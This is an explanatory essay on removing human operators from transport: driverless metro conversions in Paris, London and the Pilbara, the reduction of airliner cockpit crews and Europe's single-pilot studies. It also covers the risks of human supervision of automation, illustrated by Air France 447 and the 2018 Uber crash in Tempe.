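Some of this expense has little to do with removing drivers. UITP observes that replacing the signals on any busy old line is difficult, whatever the grade of automation. A city whose signals are wearing out faces most of that disruption anyway, so the extra cost of going driverless is smaller than the total bill suggests. Still, UITP's *Brownfield metro automations* describes full automation as a far less obvious choice for an existing line than for a new one, even though the association promotes it.

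### Paris Line 1

Line 1 is the oldest metro line in Paris and one of the busiest. It was a fairly good candidate for conversion to driverless operation because, as Hawkins notes, both tracks share a shallow tunnel, the stations are close together and most platforms are straight.

RATP, the operator, first strengthened the platforms and installed platform doors, working mostly at night while drivers continued to run the trains by day. In November 2011 the first driverless trains began to carry passengers on the same tracks as trains with drivers. RATP gradually replaced the old trains over the following year, and the last train with a driver left the line in December 2012. Running both kinds of train at once was awkward for the control room, but it allowed RATP to find faults while most of the service still had drivers.

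When RATP automated Line 1 of the Paris Metro, the old trains were still usable, so it moved them to Line 4. It made none of Line 1's roughly 200 drivers redundant. Some transferred to other lines and some became supervisors. Reusing the trains and reassigning the drivers would have been much harder in a city with only one or two metro lines. The conversion cost about €600 million, most of it for new trains.

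According to slides published by the Florence School of Regulation (2016), the line can now run a train every 85 seconds, carry 30% more passengers, partly because they can stand where the cabs used to be, and return to normal within minutes of an incident. Controllers can add trains at short notice, for example when a concert ends. One summer, the line ran a train every 100 seconds all day while engineers worked on the parallel line A.

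These are all claims from a list of advantages, and the conversion introduced new trains, new controls and platform doors at the same time. The same equipment might have produced much of the extra capacity even with drivers aboard. The ability to add trains at short notice is easier to attribute to driverless operation, since nobody has to be found to drive them. Hawkins reports a payback period of 15 years for the project.

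### Later conversions and what they achieved

Nuremberg converted a line in 2009, before Paris did. By the end of 2018, seven more European cities had confirmed projects, and UITP's count included Brussels, Glasgow, Lyon, Marseille and Vienna, along with Paris Line 4 and London's Docklands railway. Confirmed projects can take a long time. The Docklands railway still had its attendants in 2024, and Vienna's plan to run lines U1 to U5 unattended extends to 2050, according to Senk. Madrid is now converting its Line 6, a case included in Community of Metros' *Metro Automation*, which compares projects across metro operators.

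Paris converted Line 4 the same way as Line 1. Work began in 2016, and trains with and without drivers shared the line from September 2022 to December 2023. RATP Dev reports that the line then ran 102% of its planned peak service, up from 91%. Energy use fell by 15%, and trespassing on the track fell to zero in 2024.

This before-and-after comparison of one line was published by a company that sells its expertise in automation. It doesn't include a similar unconverted line for comparison, and the converted line gained new equipment and two stations in the same period. Trespassing probably did end, but because of the platform doors, which would also have worked with a driver in the cab. The improvement in peak service is more plausibly due to automation, because a driverless train cannot be cancelled for lack of a driver.

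According to 2019 UITP figures cited by RATP Dev, fully automated metros had operating costs 15% to 30% lower than conventional lines, and 25% to 35% lower for each kilometre that a train runs. They could also provide the same service with 5% to 10% fewer trains. UITP based these figures on the experience of operators that had already automated. The savings come from energy and better use of trains as well as wages, so they do not show how many jobs were lost. Automated lines also tend to be newer than the lines they are compared with, and new lines are usually cheaper to run, with or without drivers. The figures are therefore a better guide for a city planning a new line than for one with an old line.

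Staff savings also depend on what happens to the former drivers. Moving them into supervision, maintenance or customer service, as Paris did, makes conversion easier to accept but delays the saving in wages. A more cautious city could stop at GoA3, though it would still pay an attendant on every train. Eric Peissel of the engineering firm WSP told RATP Dev that GoA3 can give an existing line a good return without the high cost of platform doors.

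### London's £7 billion question

In August 2020 Transport for London (TfL) prepared a business case for driverless trains across the whole Underground. A copy leaked to the drivers' union, Aslef, in October. The government was negotiating over money to keep TfL running during the pandemic, and Prime Minister Boris Johnson wanted to make driverless trains a condition of future funding, according to BBC News' *Driverless trains 'poor value' says leaked TfL study*.

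TfL put the capital cost of full automation at over £7 billion. After subtracting savings in running costs and extra revenue, it arrived at a net cost of £5.6 billion, as quoted in Transport Network's *Driverless London Underground offers 'poor value for money'*. The savings and revenue together were therefore worth only about £1.4 billion. TfL also gave the reduction in operating costs as 5% relative to the upfront cost. If this means the total saved over the life of the equipment, it comes to

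$$0.05 \times £7\text{ billion} = £350\text{ million},$$

and about three-quarters of the £1.4 billion would have to come from extra revenue. It is unlikely to be a yearly saving, because £350 million a year would repay the whole investment in twenty years.

The saving was so small mainly because TfL thought every train would still need a member of staff to help passengers and deal with problems, given the narrow tunnels, long distances between some stations and awkward platforms. This person could be less qualified than a driver, but as Hawkins explains, paying one on every train cancels most of the saving. London would have paid for GoA4 equipment while its staff costs stayed closer to those of GoA3.

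Driverless trains might have been slower because, at each stop, gap fillers would have to slide out from the platform, the platform doors would have to open and close, and the system would have to confirm that the gap fillers had retracted. TfL still expected fewer staff errors and quicker recovery after disruption. Passengers would also have gained a great deal from level boarding and platform doors, but London could install those and keep its drivers. The biggest gain came from GoA2 driving, which TfL was already introducing on some of its oldest lines.

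Results differed a good deal from line to line:

- The Victoria line had a better case than the Piccadilly, because it has a small fleet and few platforms and is busy along its whole length.
- The sub-surface lines, such as the Metropolitan and District, had a very poor case.
- The Waterloo & City line has only four platforms and five trains. It would still have lost money, but with large benefits for passengers relative to its size.

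TfL did, however, consider conversion reasonable value for money as part of a full upgrade of a line and its trains. If a fleet lasts 40 years, driverless equipment bought with the new trains can be used for all 40. Equipment added in year 30 can be used for only ten, so it costs four times as much per year of use, even before counting the work of taking working trains apart. A city that needs new signals and trains anyway also has to justify only the extra cost of making them driverless. The rate at which old trains wear out therefore limits how quickly lines can be converted. TfL wanted to consider the idea line by line as upgrades fell due between the 2020s and the 2040s, according to the passage quoted by AOL (2020). It assumed 2032 for the Piccadilly line, for example, and 2040 for the Central.

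TfL had reasons to resist a condition the government was trying to impose, and the union that received the leak had an even clearer interest in resisting it. But the physical obstacles are real, and the comparison with Paris supports the general argument. Line 1 in Paris had suitable tunnels and platforms, and RATP could use the displaced trains elsewhere.

The government continued to pursue driverless trains, and a later funding deal required TfL to help it study them, with a focus on the Piccadilly and Waterloo & City lines. In 2024 the mayor, Sadiq Khan, announced that the work should go no further because driverless trains "would cost billions of pounds on each line", The Independent reported in *TfL axes plans for driverless trains across London Underground*. Most of that money would have gone on trains, platform doors and signalling, according to Time Out's *TfL has officially axed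 plans for driverless tube trains in London* (2024). The new Piccadilly line trains are nevertheless designed so that they can be converted to driverless operation later, Talora reports in *Driverless tube trains ruled out by City Hall*.

### An ore railway with no passengers

The mining company Rio Tinto had an easier task in the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia, where it owns the mines, the trains, the port terminals and about 1,700 km of track. In July 2018 it ran a loaded ore train with nobody on board for the first time, about 280 km from the mines at Tom Price to the port of Cape Lambert. Controllers monitored it from Perth, more than 1,500 km away. By the end of that year, driverless trains were routine across the network.

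Removing the driver saved Rio Tinto wages and the trips needed to change drivers along the way. A round trip takes about 40 hours with loading and unloading, far too long for one shift, so the company used to send relief drivers by road across empty country to meet the trains. The railway had no platforms to protect and no passengers to evacuate, and a broken-down train could wait for a repair crew without putting anyone at risk. The railway does cross public roads, and the company installed cameras and better warning equipment at those crossings. An ore train is more than 2 km long and takes so long to stop that even a driver could rarely have avoided hitting a car stuck on a crossing.

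Even on the ore railway, the work finished about three years late and cost about US$940 million, nearly twice the first budget, or roughly US$550,000 per kilometre of track. TfL's estimate for the Underground, which has about 400 km of line, was over £17 million per kilometre. Most of the difference comes from the stations, tunnels and crowded trains that an ore railway does not have.

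## Why did the airliner cockpit shrink from five people to two and stop there?

Airlines have removed three of the five people from the cockpit, and autopilots do most of the flying. Airliners still carry two pilots in large part because a plane with a problem can't stop and wait for help, as a driverless train usually can. It has to keep flying until it reaches a runway, which may take hours, and somebody or something has to control it until then.

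In the 1950s a cockpit could hold a captain, a copilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Many flights had fewer. In 1931 most American airliners had a single pilot (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981, *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*), so crews grew for about twenty years before they began to shrink.

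### Radio operator, navigator, flight engineer

The radio operator exchanged Morse messages with the ground on long flights. Better long-range voice radio made the job unnecessary in the 1940s and 1950s, because pilots could talk to controllers themselves. The navigator worked out the aircraft's position over oceans, partly from the stars. Doppler radar, which measures speed over the ground, and inertial navigation, which calculates position from the aircraft's accelerations, replaced the navigator in the 1960s and 1970s.

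In both cases a device did the skilled part of the job and the pilots took on the rest, such as talking on the radio and entering the route. McLucas and colleagues list no dispute over either job in their chronology, but it mainly covers American domestic flights, which had less need for navigators.

The flight engineer was much harder to remove. Pan American began carrying a mechanic on some aircraft in 1933 to make repairs in the air or at remote stops, and two years later its flying boats had a flight engineer in the regular crew. After the Second World War, airlines flew some four-engine aircraft with only two pilots. A series of accidents led President Truman to order an inquiry in 1947. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main American pilots' union, joined the flight engineers in asking for a third crew member, partly because pilots now had to do radio and navigation work.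 Most manufacturers and airlines objected. The airlines said the engineer's old duties no longer existed on domestic routes.

The unions won a rule that, from 1948, required any new transport aircraft weighing more than 80,000 pounds (about 36 tonnes) at take-off to carry a flight engineer, so the first big American jets had three cockpit seats. By 1961 pilots and engineers were fighting over who should sit in the third.

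In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with an assessment of workload, and approved the Douglas DC-9 for two pilots. By then, automatic systems could do much of the engineer's work of managing fuel, electrical power and cabin pressure. The pilots still had to deal with faults, but manufacturers put the controls within the pilots' reach instead of on a separate engineer's panel.

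Airlines flew the Boeing 737 with either two or three crew members in the cockpit. The FAA approved it for two in 1967, but arbitrators gave United Air Lines' pilots a third crew member in 1970, and three other airlines followed. In 1971 an arbitrator let Aloha Airlines use two because its Hawaiian routes had light traffic and good weather. When Wien, an Alaskan airline, cut its crews to two in 1977, its pilots went on strike. A board appointed by President Carter settled the strike in 1979 in favor of two-person crews. United kept three people in its 737 cockpits until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*.

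### The 1981 task force

The argument reached a crisis over the DC-9-80, a newer version of the DC-9 that the FAA approved for two pilots in August 1980. ALPA objected strongly. An agreement with the union averted a walkout on 2 March 1981 and led to an independent review, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. Three days later President Reagan appointed John McLucas, a former head of the FAA, Fred Drinkwater of NASA and Lieutenant General Howard Leaf of the Air Force. They had 120 days to decide whether two people could safely fly the DC-9-80 and the coming generation of jets, including the Boeing 757 and 767.

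ALPA argued that a third person gave an extra margin when the workload was high, watched for other aircraft and could help if a pilot collapsed. It did not generally claim that aircraft with two pilots were unsafe, and it conceded that the third person might one day become unnecessary. The manufacturers and airlines replied that an underused third person could get bored and distract the others.

McLucas and colleagues held ten days of hearings, rode in cockpits on dozens of flights and commissioned their own analysis of 230 accidents to American passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. In 74 of these accidents, investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

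| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Crews of two | Crews of three |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Crews of two look better in the first three rows and worse in the last. The order reverses because crews of two flew shorter flights. Dividing the rates per departure by the rates per hour gives an average flight of about 0.9 hours for crews of two and 1.8 hours for crews of three. The task force preferred to count by departure because most accidents happen near airports. Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and most of it came from passengers and crew hurt by turbulence on Boeing 747s, which has little to do with crew size.

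The results of other studies depended just as much on how accidents were counted. The FAA had found a lower accident rate for two-person crews after excluding accidents that the crew could not have influenced. When the task force applied the FAA's criteria more consistently, it excluded another 50 accidents, and two-person crews then did slightly worse, though the difference was not significant.

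ALPA's best evidence came from NASA's voluntary reporting system, in which crews of two reported more departures from their assigned altitude and more problems with distraction than crews of three. In near-collisions that crews of three noticed in time, the third person had seen the other aircraft first in 37% of cases, close to the one-third expected if all three were equally likely to see it, despite having a poorer view. But nobody verified these reports, and crews of two did not have a higher accident rate.

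The task force also examined how Douglas, the manufacturer, had measured the pilots' workload. Douglas had timed each task and flown realistic airline routes with simulated failures, including a pilot's collapse. ALPA objected that averages could hide the busiest moments and that timing physical tasks missed mental effort. McLucas and colleagues accepted some of these criticisms, but thought ALPA's alternative, counting the duties in operating manuals, was worse. They also rejected its proposal to test each new aircraft with two-person and three-person crews, because differences between individual pilots would obscure any effect of the third person.

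They agreed unanimously that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that a third "would not be justified in the interest of safety". They found the same was potentially true of the 757, the 767 and the European Airbus A310, and even of large long-range aircraft if relief pilots were aboard on flights of more than about eight hours. For the problems ALPA had raised, they recommended other remedies, such as electronic collision warnings and a ban on unnecessary conversation at critical moments.

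The statistics alone do not establish that crews of two were "at least as safe", because with only 74 crew-related accidents, a modest difference in either direction could have gone unnoticed. The finding is more convincing given that crews of two had already made more than 19 million departures. Pilots used to crews of three doubted that two were as safe, while those used to crews of two generally did not.

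The decision came just in time to affect Boeing's new airliners. Key.Aero reports that Eastern, the first airline to order the 757, had nearly given it a third cockpit seat, and the first 767s were also due to have three. Boeing later gave even the 747 a two-person cockpit, in a version that entered service in 1989.

### What the second pilot does

Since the 1960s, some airliners have been able to land themselves in fog on runways with suitable radio equipment. The pilots still choose the runway, set up the approach, watch it and abandon it if something looks wrong. This is supervised operation, as is a long cruise on autopilot. In both cases the autopilot does the flying, which is only part of each pilot's job.

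One of the second pilot's duties is to check the first. An autopilot holding 35,000 feet can measure how far off it is, but a decision is harder to check because there is often no such number to compare it with. If a passenger has a heart attack and the captain picks an airport, the copilot can ask whether it has a long enough runway, decent weather and a hospital nearby. A computer could check some of these things, but it would also have to determine which of them mattered that day.

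The pilots also share the work. Normally one flies while the other handles the radio and monitors the flight. If smoke appears, someone wearing an oxygen mask and goggles may have to switch off electrical systems one by one to see whether it clears. Someone also has to fly the aircraft and prepare to land. ALPA adds that two pilots side by side can coordinate with a nod or a gesture.

The third duty is to take over if the other pilot becomes incapacitated. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American accident data from the 1980s. In scheduled airline service, pilots became incapacitated 51 times, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. In charter and similar flying, there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. These were different kinds of flying, so the figures do not give comparable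 risks, but they show what can happen when there is no second pilot to take over.

Subtle impairment seems much more common than collapse. In a survey of European pilots, respondents had noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The survey did not define the term, and many answers probably describe tiredness. A second pilot can notice sweating, closing eyes or an odd answer, and then ask about it. In a 1971 experiment, pilots feigned subtle incapacitation, and their colleagues took 90 seconds on average to detect it. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck found no device good enough to replace the second pilot at this task.

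Even if a system detects that the only pilot has collapsed just after take-off, the aircraft still has to climb, choose an airport, fly there and land without help. An airliner that is safe with one pilot must therefore be almost able to fly with none. Going from three people to two required much less automation, because removing the flight engineer still left a spare pilot. This is probably the best explanation of why crews stopped shrinking at two.

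### The European study of 2025

Airbus and another manufacturer, Dassault, asked the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, in 2017 to consider airline flights with one pilot, according to Forbes BiH. Airbus also worked with Cathay Pacific on a plan to have one pilot in the cockpit for most of a long-haul flight by 2025. EASA commissioned a study led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, which reported in June 2025 on two concepts:

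- In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots are aboard, but one flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps.
- In single-pilot operations, one pilot flies from take-off to landing with nobody else in the cockpit.

For the first concept, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) compares how two pilots now deal with 25 situations, from a routine radio call to a hijacking, with how a lone pilot would. It draws on published research, interviews with industry, the survey of pilots and two sets of simulator experiments. One set, in an Airbus A320 simulator, examined sleep and boredom, and the other, in an A350 simulator, examined normal flight and equipment failures. The lone pilot's shift lasted 150 minutes.

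Waking the other pilot was a poor fallback. People can be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, so the woken pilot should not take the controls or make important decisions straight away. In the simulator, most pilots struggled to stick to a fixed recovery time, and several called it unrealistic, especially when the captain was the one waking up. Crews also found it hard to work as a team again after an interrupted rest.

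A rapid loss of cabin pressure leaves even less time, because at 35,000 feet a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask within that time. The aircraft could begin an emergency descent by itself, but both pilots might already be unconscious.

Some obstacles are more ordinary. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet visits on average, which is less than the 150-minute shift. In the A320 experiment, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was at the controls, and several of those pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. A flight attendant could check on the pilot every 15 minutes but could miss a subtle problem, and many cargo flights have no flight attendants.

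The experiments had mixed results. Crews dealt with an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as without one, but the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started, so the experiment did not test how well a pilot performs when woken by an emergency. In another session, a pilot dealing with a sick passenger chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned. The samples were small, so neither result is strong evidence.

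Zon and Roelen concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They did not estimate how many more accidents there would be, or claim that flying with one pilot in the cruise could never be safe enough. Their conclusion applies only to today's cockpits, because Airbus and other manufacturers had not given them details of the equipment they planned to install. It is formally the contractor's opinion, though EASA agrees with it in its own summary.

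For flights with one pilot throughout, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck considered several substitutes for the second:

- Airlines could fly today's aircraft with one pilot, as owners already fly some small ones. But regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, so this would fail the test of equivalence.
- A trained flight attendant or another employee could take over in an emergency. The airline would have to keep that person in practice and have one on every flight, including cargo flights.
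- Automation could replace the second pilot, but it cannot yet match a person's judgment in an unpredictable emergency.
- A pilot on the ground could help. One who watched a single flight throughout would save no labour. One who watched several might be bored for hours and then suddenly overloaded, and everything would depend on a secure radio link.

EASA now plans to introduce new cockpit technology before considering smaller crews. Its rulemaking is to focus on a "smart cockpit" that would reduce workload, monitor the crew's performance and alertness, detect incapacitation and protect against security threats. Zon and Roelen also want systems that guide a pilot through failures and give a returning pilot a summary of what has happened. Airlines would first use this equipment with two pilots, and EASA would consider new ways of operating only if the data showed a safety benefit. Paris similarly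 introduced driverless metro trains while trains with drivers were still running.

### The manufacturers' case and the unions'

The manufacturers' best argument is that one pilot already flies alone at times. European rules let a pilot nap for up to 45 minutes during the cruise while the other flies, and pilots also leave the cockpit to use the toilet. Airbus's plans would extend the time one pilot spends alone, but in an aircraft designed for it, with systems to help the pilot deal with failures and to monitor the pilot for drowsiness. Two pilots might then be enough on long flights that now carry relief pilots.

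Supporters also say that planned sleep would reduce fatigue, which is a problem now. AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* reports that, in a 2026 survey of 7,200 European pilots, 76.8% said they had experienced at least one microsleep while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. The European pilots' association published the survey, and tired pilots may have been more likely to answer it. The result can support either side, because it suggests that pilots need more sleep but also that it would be unwise to leave one of them alone.

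Zon and Roelen expect airlines to gain little economically from having only one pilot in the cockpit unless regulators also allow longer duty periods, and the airlines would have to pay for new equipment, procedures and training. The German pilots' union suspects that longer duty periods are the aim, and opposes having only one pilot in the cockpit in any phase of flight. It welcomes technology that improves safety, but argues in FliegerWeb's *VC lehnt Single Pilot Operations ab* that nothing can yet make up for losing the only human at the controls. It also considers data links too slow and too open to attack for a pilot on the ground to take over.

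ALPA makes a broader argument from the malfunctions that pilots keep from becoming accidents. On Cleared to Dream, it estimates that 99.9994% of malfunctions in which pilots intervene do not end in an accident. Accident records therefore leave out most of what pilots do. But the estimate does not show how many of those malfunctions one pilot could have handled alone, which is the number that matters for crew size.

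Simulator comparisons offer more direct evidence, and ALPA says that crews of two kept to the flight path better than lone pilots did. Flight Safety Foundation describes one comparison in which 36 airline pilots flew a Boeing 737-800 simulator in different crew arrangements. Because they use a present-day cockpit, experiments like this are better evidence against removing a pilot from existing aircraft than against designing a new aircraft for a single pilot.

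Both sides have money or jobs at stake, as they did in 1981. The unions have the stronger case for now, because the manufacturers have not published evidence that their new cockpits would be as safe with one pilot as today's are with two.

### Small aircraft, cargo and air taxis

Aviation has gone further in removing pilots from smaller aircraft, where fewer lives are at risk. Regulators already certify some business jets for one pilot, including the Pilatus PC-24 and the HondaJet, although European rules require two for commercial flights in any jet. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck describe emergency systems in some small aircraft that choose an airport and land there. A passenger can start the landing by pressing a button, or the system can start it when it detects that the pilot is not flying. Garmin has sold such a system since 2020. In December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure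 and landed near Denver using Garmin's system. The two pilots aboard were conscious and let the system continue.

This automates the fallback and leaves normal flying to a pilot, the reverse of what an autopilot does. It is easier to justify than removing a pilot from an airliner, because the system only has to do better than having nobody able to fly the aircraft.

Cargo aircraft carry no passengers, but people on the ground are still at risk. In November 2023 the American company Reliable Robotics test-flew a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine cargo aircraft, with nobody aboard while a pilot supervised from a control centre. The company still needed the FAA's approval to use the system in service.

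China has gone furthest toward carrying passengers without a pilot on board. In October 2023 its regulator certified the EHang EH216-S, an electric aircraft with two passenger seats and no pilot's controls. In March 2025 the regulator gave two operators permission to carry paying passengers, initially on sightseeing flights, with staff monitoring from the ground. The aircraft makes only short, low flights on set routes and is never far from a place to land.

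## Is a person who only watches the automation a safe halfway step?

In supervised operation, the machine does the routine work and a person steps in when it fails. Airline pilots have worked roughly like this for decades, with a very good safety record. But the person has to notice the failure in time and know what to do about it, and automation tends to make both harder.

### Bainbridge's argument

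The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about control rooms in process industries such as chemicals, with some examples from aircraft.

Her argument starts with a designer who thinks people are unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator keeps whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which is often an arbitrary mix of difficult tasks. The operator also has to check that the automation is working and take over if it is not.

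Taking over from the automation requires skill, and skill fades without practice. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while beginners overshot and had to correct themselves. An expert who has only watched for a long time may handle the controls like a beginner. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because it happens when something is wrong.

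A person who only watches the automation may also understand the process less well. People learn how a process behaves by running it and seeing the results, and they forget most of what they hear in a classroom. The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand. Bainbridge worried that their successors would never acquire the knowledge the automation relied on.

Even an expert needs time to work out what a system is doing before taking control. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how it was behaving. Somebody who has to take over suddenly can't prepare this way and must act on very little information.

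A person watching the automation also cannot check each decision as it happens if the computer decides faster and takes more into account. The person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. The automation may hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

The problems with having a person only watch the automation get worse as the automation improves. Operators get regular practice when a system fails often, so a system that hardly ever fails may need the most expensive operator training.

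Bainbridge did not conclude that a person should never be the fallback. Her advice depends on how quickly a failure becomes dangerous and whether the machine can simply stop:

| Situation | Bainbridge's advice | A comparable case in transport |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping is simple and cheap | Stop automatically | An elevator with a faulty door |
| The process can be left alone for several minutes | Let a person work out what is happening and take over | An airliner in cruise with a minor electrical fault |
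| There is a little time, but not enough to think | Drill a first response on a realistic simulator until it needs no thought | An airliner that loses its speed readings |
| The failure takes a few seconds and gives no warning | Respond automatically, or don't build the system if failure would cost too much | A car closing on a pedestrian |

By this reasoning, a driver is in a worse position than a pilot. A car can usually stop more easily than an aircraft, but its driver often has only seconds to take over.

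*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends Bainbridge's argument to training and written procedures. Engineers often treat variation in what people do as a fault to remove, although procedures and machines depend on people's ability to adapt.

### How well do people watch?

Bainbridge concluded from Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention to something on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. In the best known of these experiments, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial and had to report the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far as usual. Making people keep a log does not solve this problem, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

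A road is more interesting than a blank dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply exactly to drivers. But later research on automation found a similar weakness. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviews studies of automation complacency, in which people watch a system too little because it seldom fails. Researchers have found it in simulated industrial control, air traffic control and aviation crashes, and the NTSB found it in the grounding of a passenger ship. Complacency is less of a problem in simple tasks. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare.

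This does not prove that better automation makes supervised operation more dangerous. Accidents depend on both the number of failures and the share of them that the person misses:

$$\text{uncaught failures} = \text{failures} \times \text{share missed}.$$

Suppose a car makes 100 dangerous mistakes over a certain distance and its driver misses 1% of them, leaving one uncaught. An improved version makes only ten mistakes, but its driver has relaxed and misses 5%. That leaves half a mistake on average, so the improved car is safer. If the driver misses 20%, two go uncaught, and the improved car is more dangerous than the original. Research shows that drivers tend to miss a larger share as the automation improves, but it has not established whether the increase is large enough to cancel the improvement on real roads.

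Automation can also help the person in charge. Bainbridge cites work by Ephrath and Young, who found that people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another study, pilots with an autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal. They planned more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, probably because they did not also have to fly it.

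Switching from watching to acting also takes time. A motorist who is awake needs far less time than the woken pilots in Zon and Roelen's study, but may have only a second or two to react.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, reconstructed the flight from recorders that searchers raised from the seabed two years later.

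The captain had gone to rest about eight minutes before the trouble started, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to "alternate law", a mode in which the computers no longer prevent the pilots from stalling the aircraft.

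The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds. During that time the copilot at the controls raised the nose to 11 degrees and moved his side-stick rapidly from side to side. The aircraft climbed and lost about 50 knots. His colleague told him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose for a while, but not enough.

Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, but the copilot raised it further and applied full power. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then started to fall.

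When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet a minute. The stall warning had sounded for 54 seconds. It stopped almost as soon as he came in, although the aircraft was still stalled, because the computers no longer had valid speed readings. When the copilot later correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected.

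The BEA found that the crew never connected the lost speed readings with the procedure for dealing with them and never recognised the stall. According to AeroSafety World (2012), they may have thought the warnings were false, or mistaken the aircraft's shaking for a sign that it was flying too fast. The BEA called the copilots "completely surprised", according to Flying magazine, and described their eventual state as a "total loss of cognitive control of the situation".

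The crew had many flying hours but little recent practice handling the aircraft. The copilot in the left-hand seat had logged 204 hours in the previous six months, with nine landings and 11 take-offs. Before the trip to Rio, he had not landed an A330 for more than 11 weeks. Neither copilot had trained to fly the jet by hand at high altitude, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. They had to do that for the first time in cloud at night, with false speed readings.

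The accident fits Bainbridge's account of lost skill better than her account of lost attention. The copilots were awake and fairly busy. They had warned the cabin crew about turbulence and, two minutes before the autopilot disconnected, had turned slightly left, probably to avoid bad weather. But lost skill doesn't fully explain the accident, because the stall warning was misleading and the two pilots took control from each other without saying so.

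Five of the six events in the BEA's summary of the accident concern what the crew did or failed to do. Its 41 recommendations are much broader, covering subjects such as pilot training, certification and cockpit design. In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, holding them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). Airways reports that the court found the companies should have dealt sooner with known risks, including probe icing and inadequate pilot training. The ruling reversed a 2023 acquittal. Airbus (2026) says it will appeal and points out that prosecutors had argued against a conviction.

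### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's own driving software. The safety driver at the wheel had driven the route in automated mode 73 times since finishing her training.

The NTSB compared the car's data with video from a camera facing the driver:

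| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent, and holds back the brakes for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
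| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The software tracked the woman for more than five seconds without correctly predicting her path. It based its predictions partly on an object's earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It therefore treated a person walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, several of them stationary. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them.

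Uber had added the one-second delay because it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay was supposed to give the software time to check the hazard, or the safety driver time to act, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid a crash. Otherwise it would slow down gradually, even though hard braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

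An attentive driver would probably have had enough time. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet from where it hit the woman. Police tests found that it could brake at 0.92 g, or 29.6 feet per second squared. From 44 mph, which is 64.5 feet per second, the stopping distance was about

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{64.5^2}{2 \times 29.6} \approx 70 \text{ feet}.$$

That left 173 feet, or about 2.7 seconds, to notice her and start braking. The NTSB estimates two to four seconds. The safety driver looked up with about one second left.

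The operator had spent 34% of her time looking down while the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She told investigators she had been using the tablet for viewing the route and reporting unusual events, but the tablet's data showed no interaction near the time of the crash. Her phone account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip.

The NTSB considers this distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It differs from the lapses in Mackworth's experiments, where people tried to keep paying attention and could not. The show was already playing before the car reached a public road, so boredom during this drive does not explain it. After dozens of trips around the same loop, complacency may have made playing the show feel safe.

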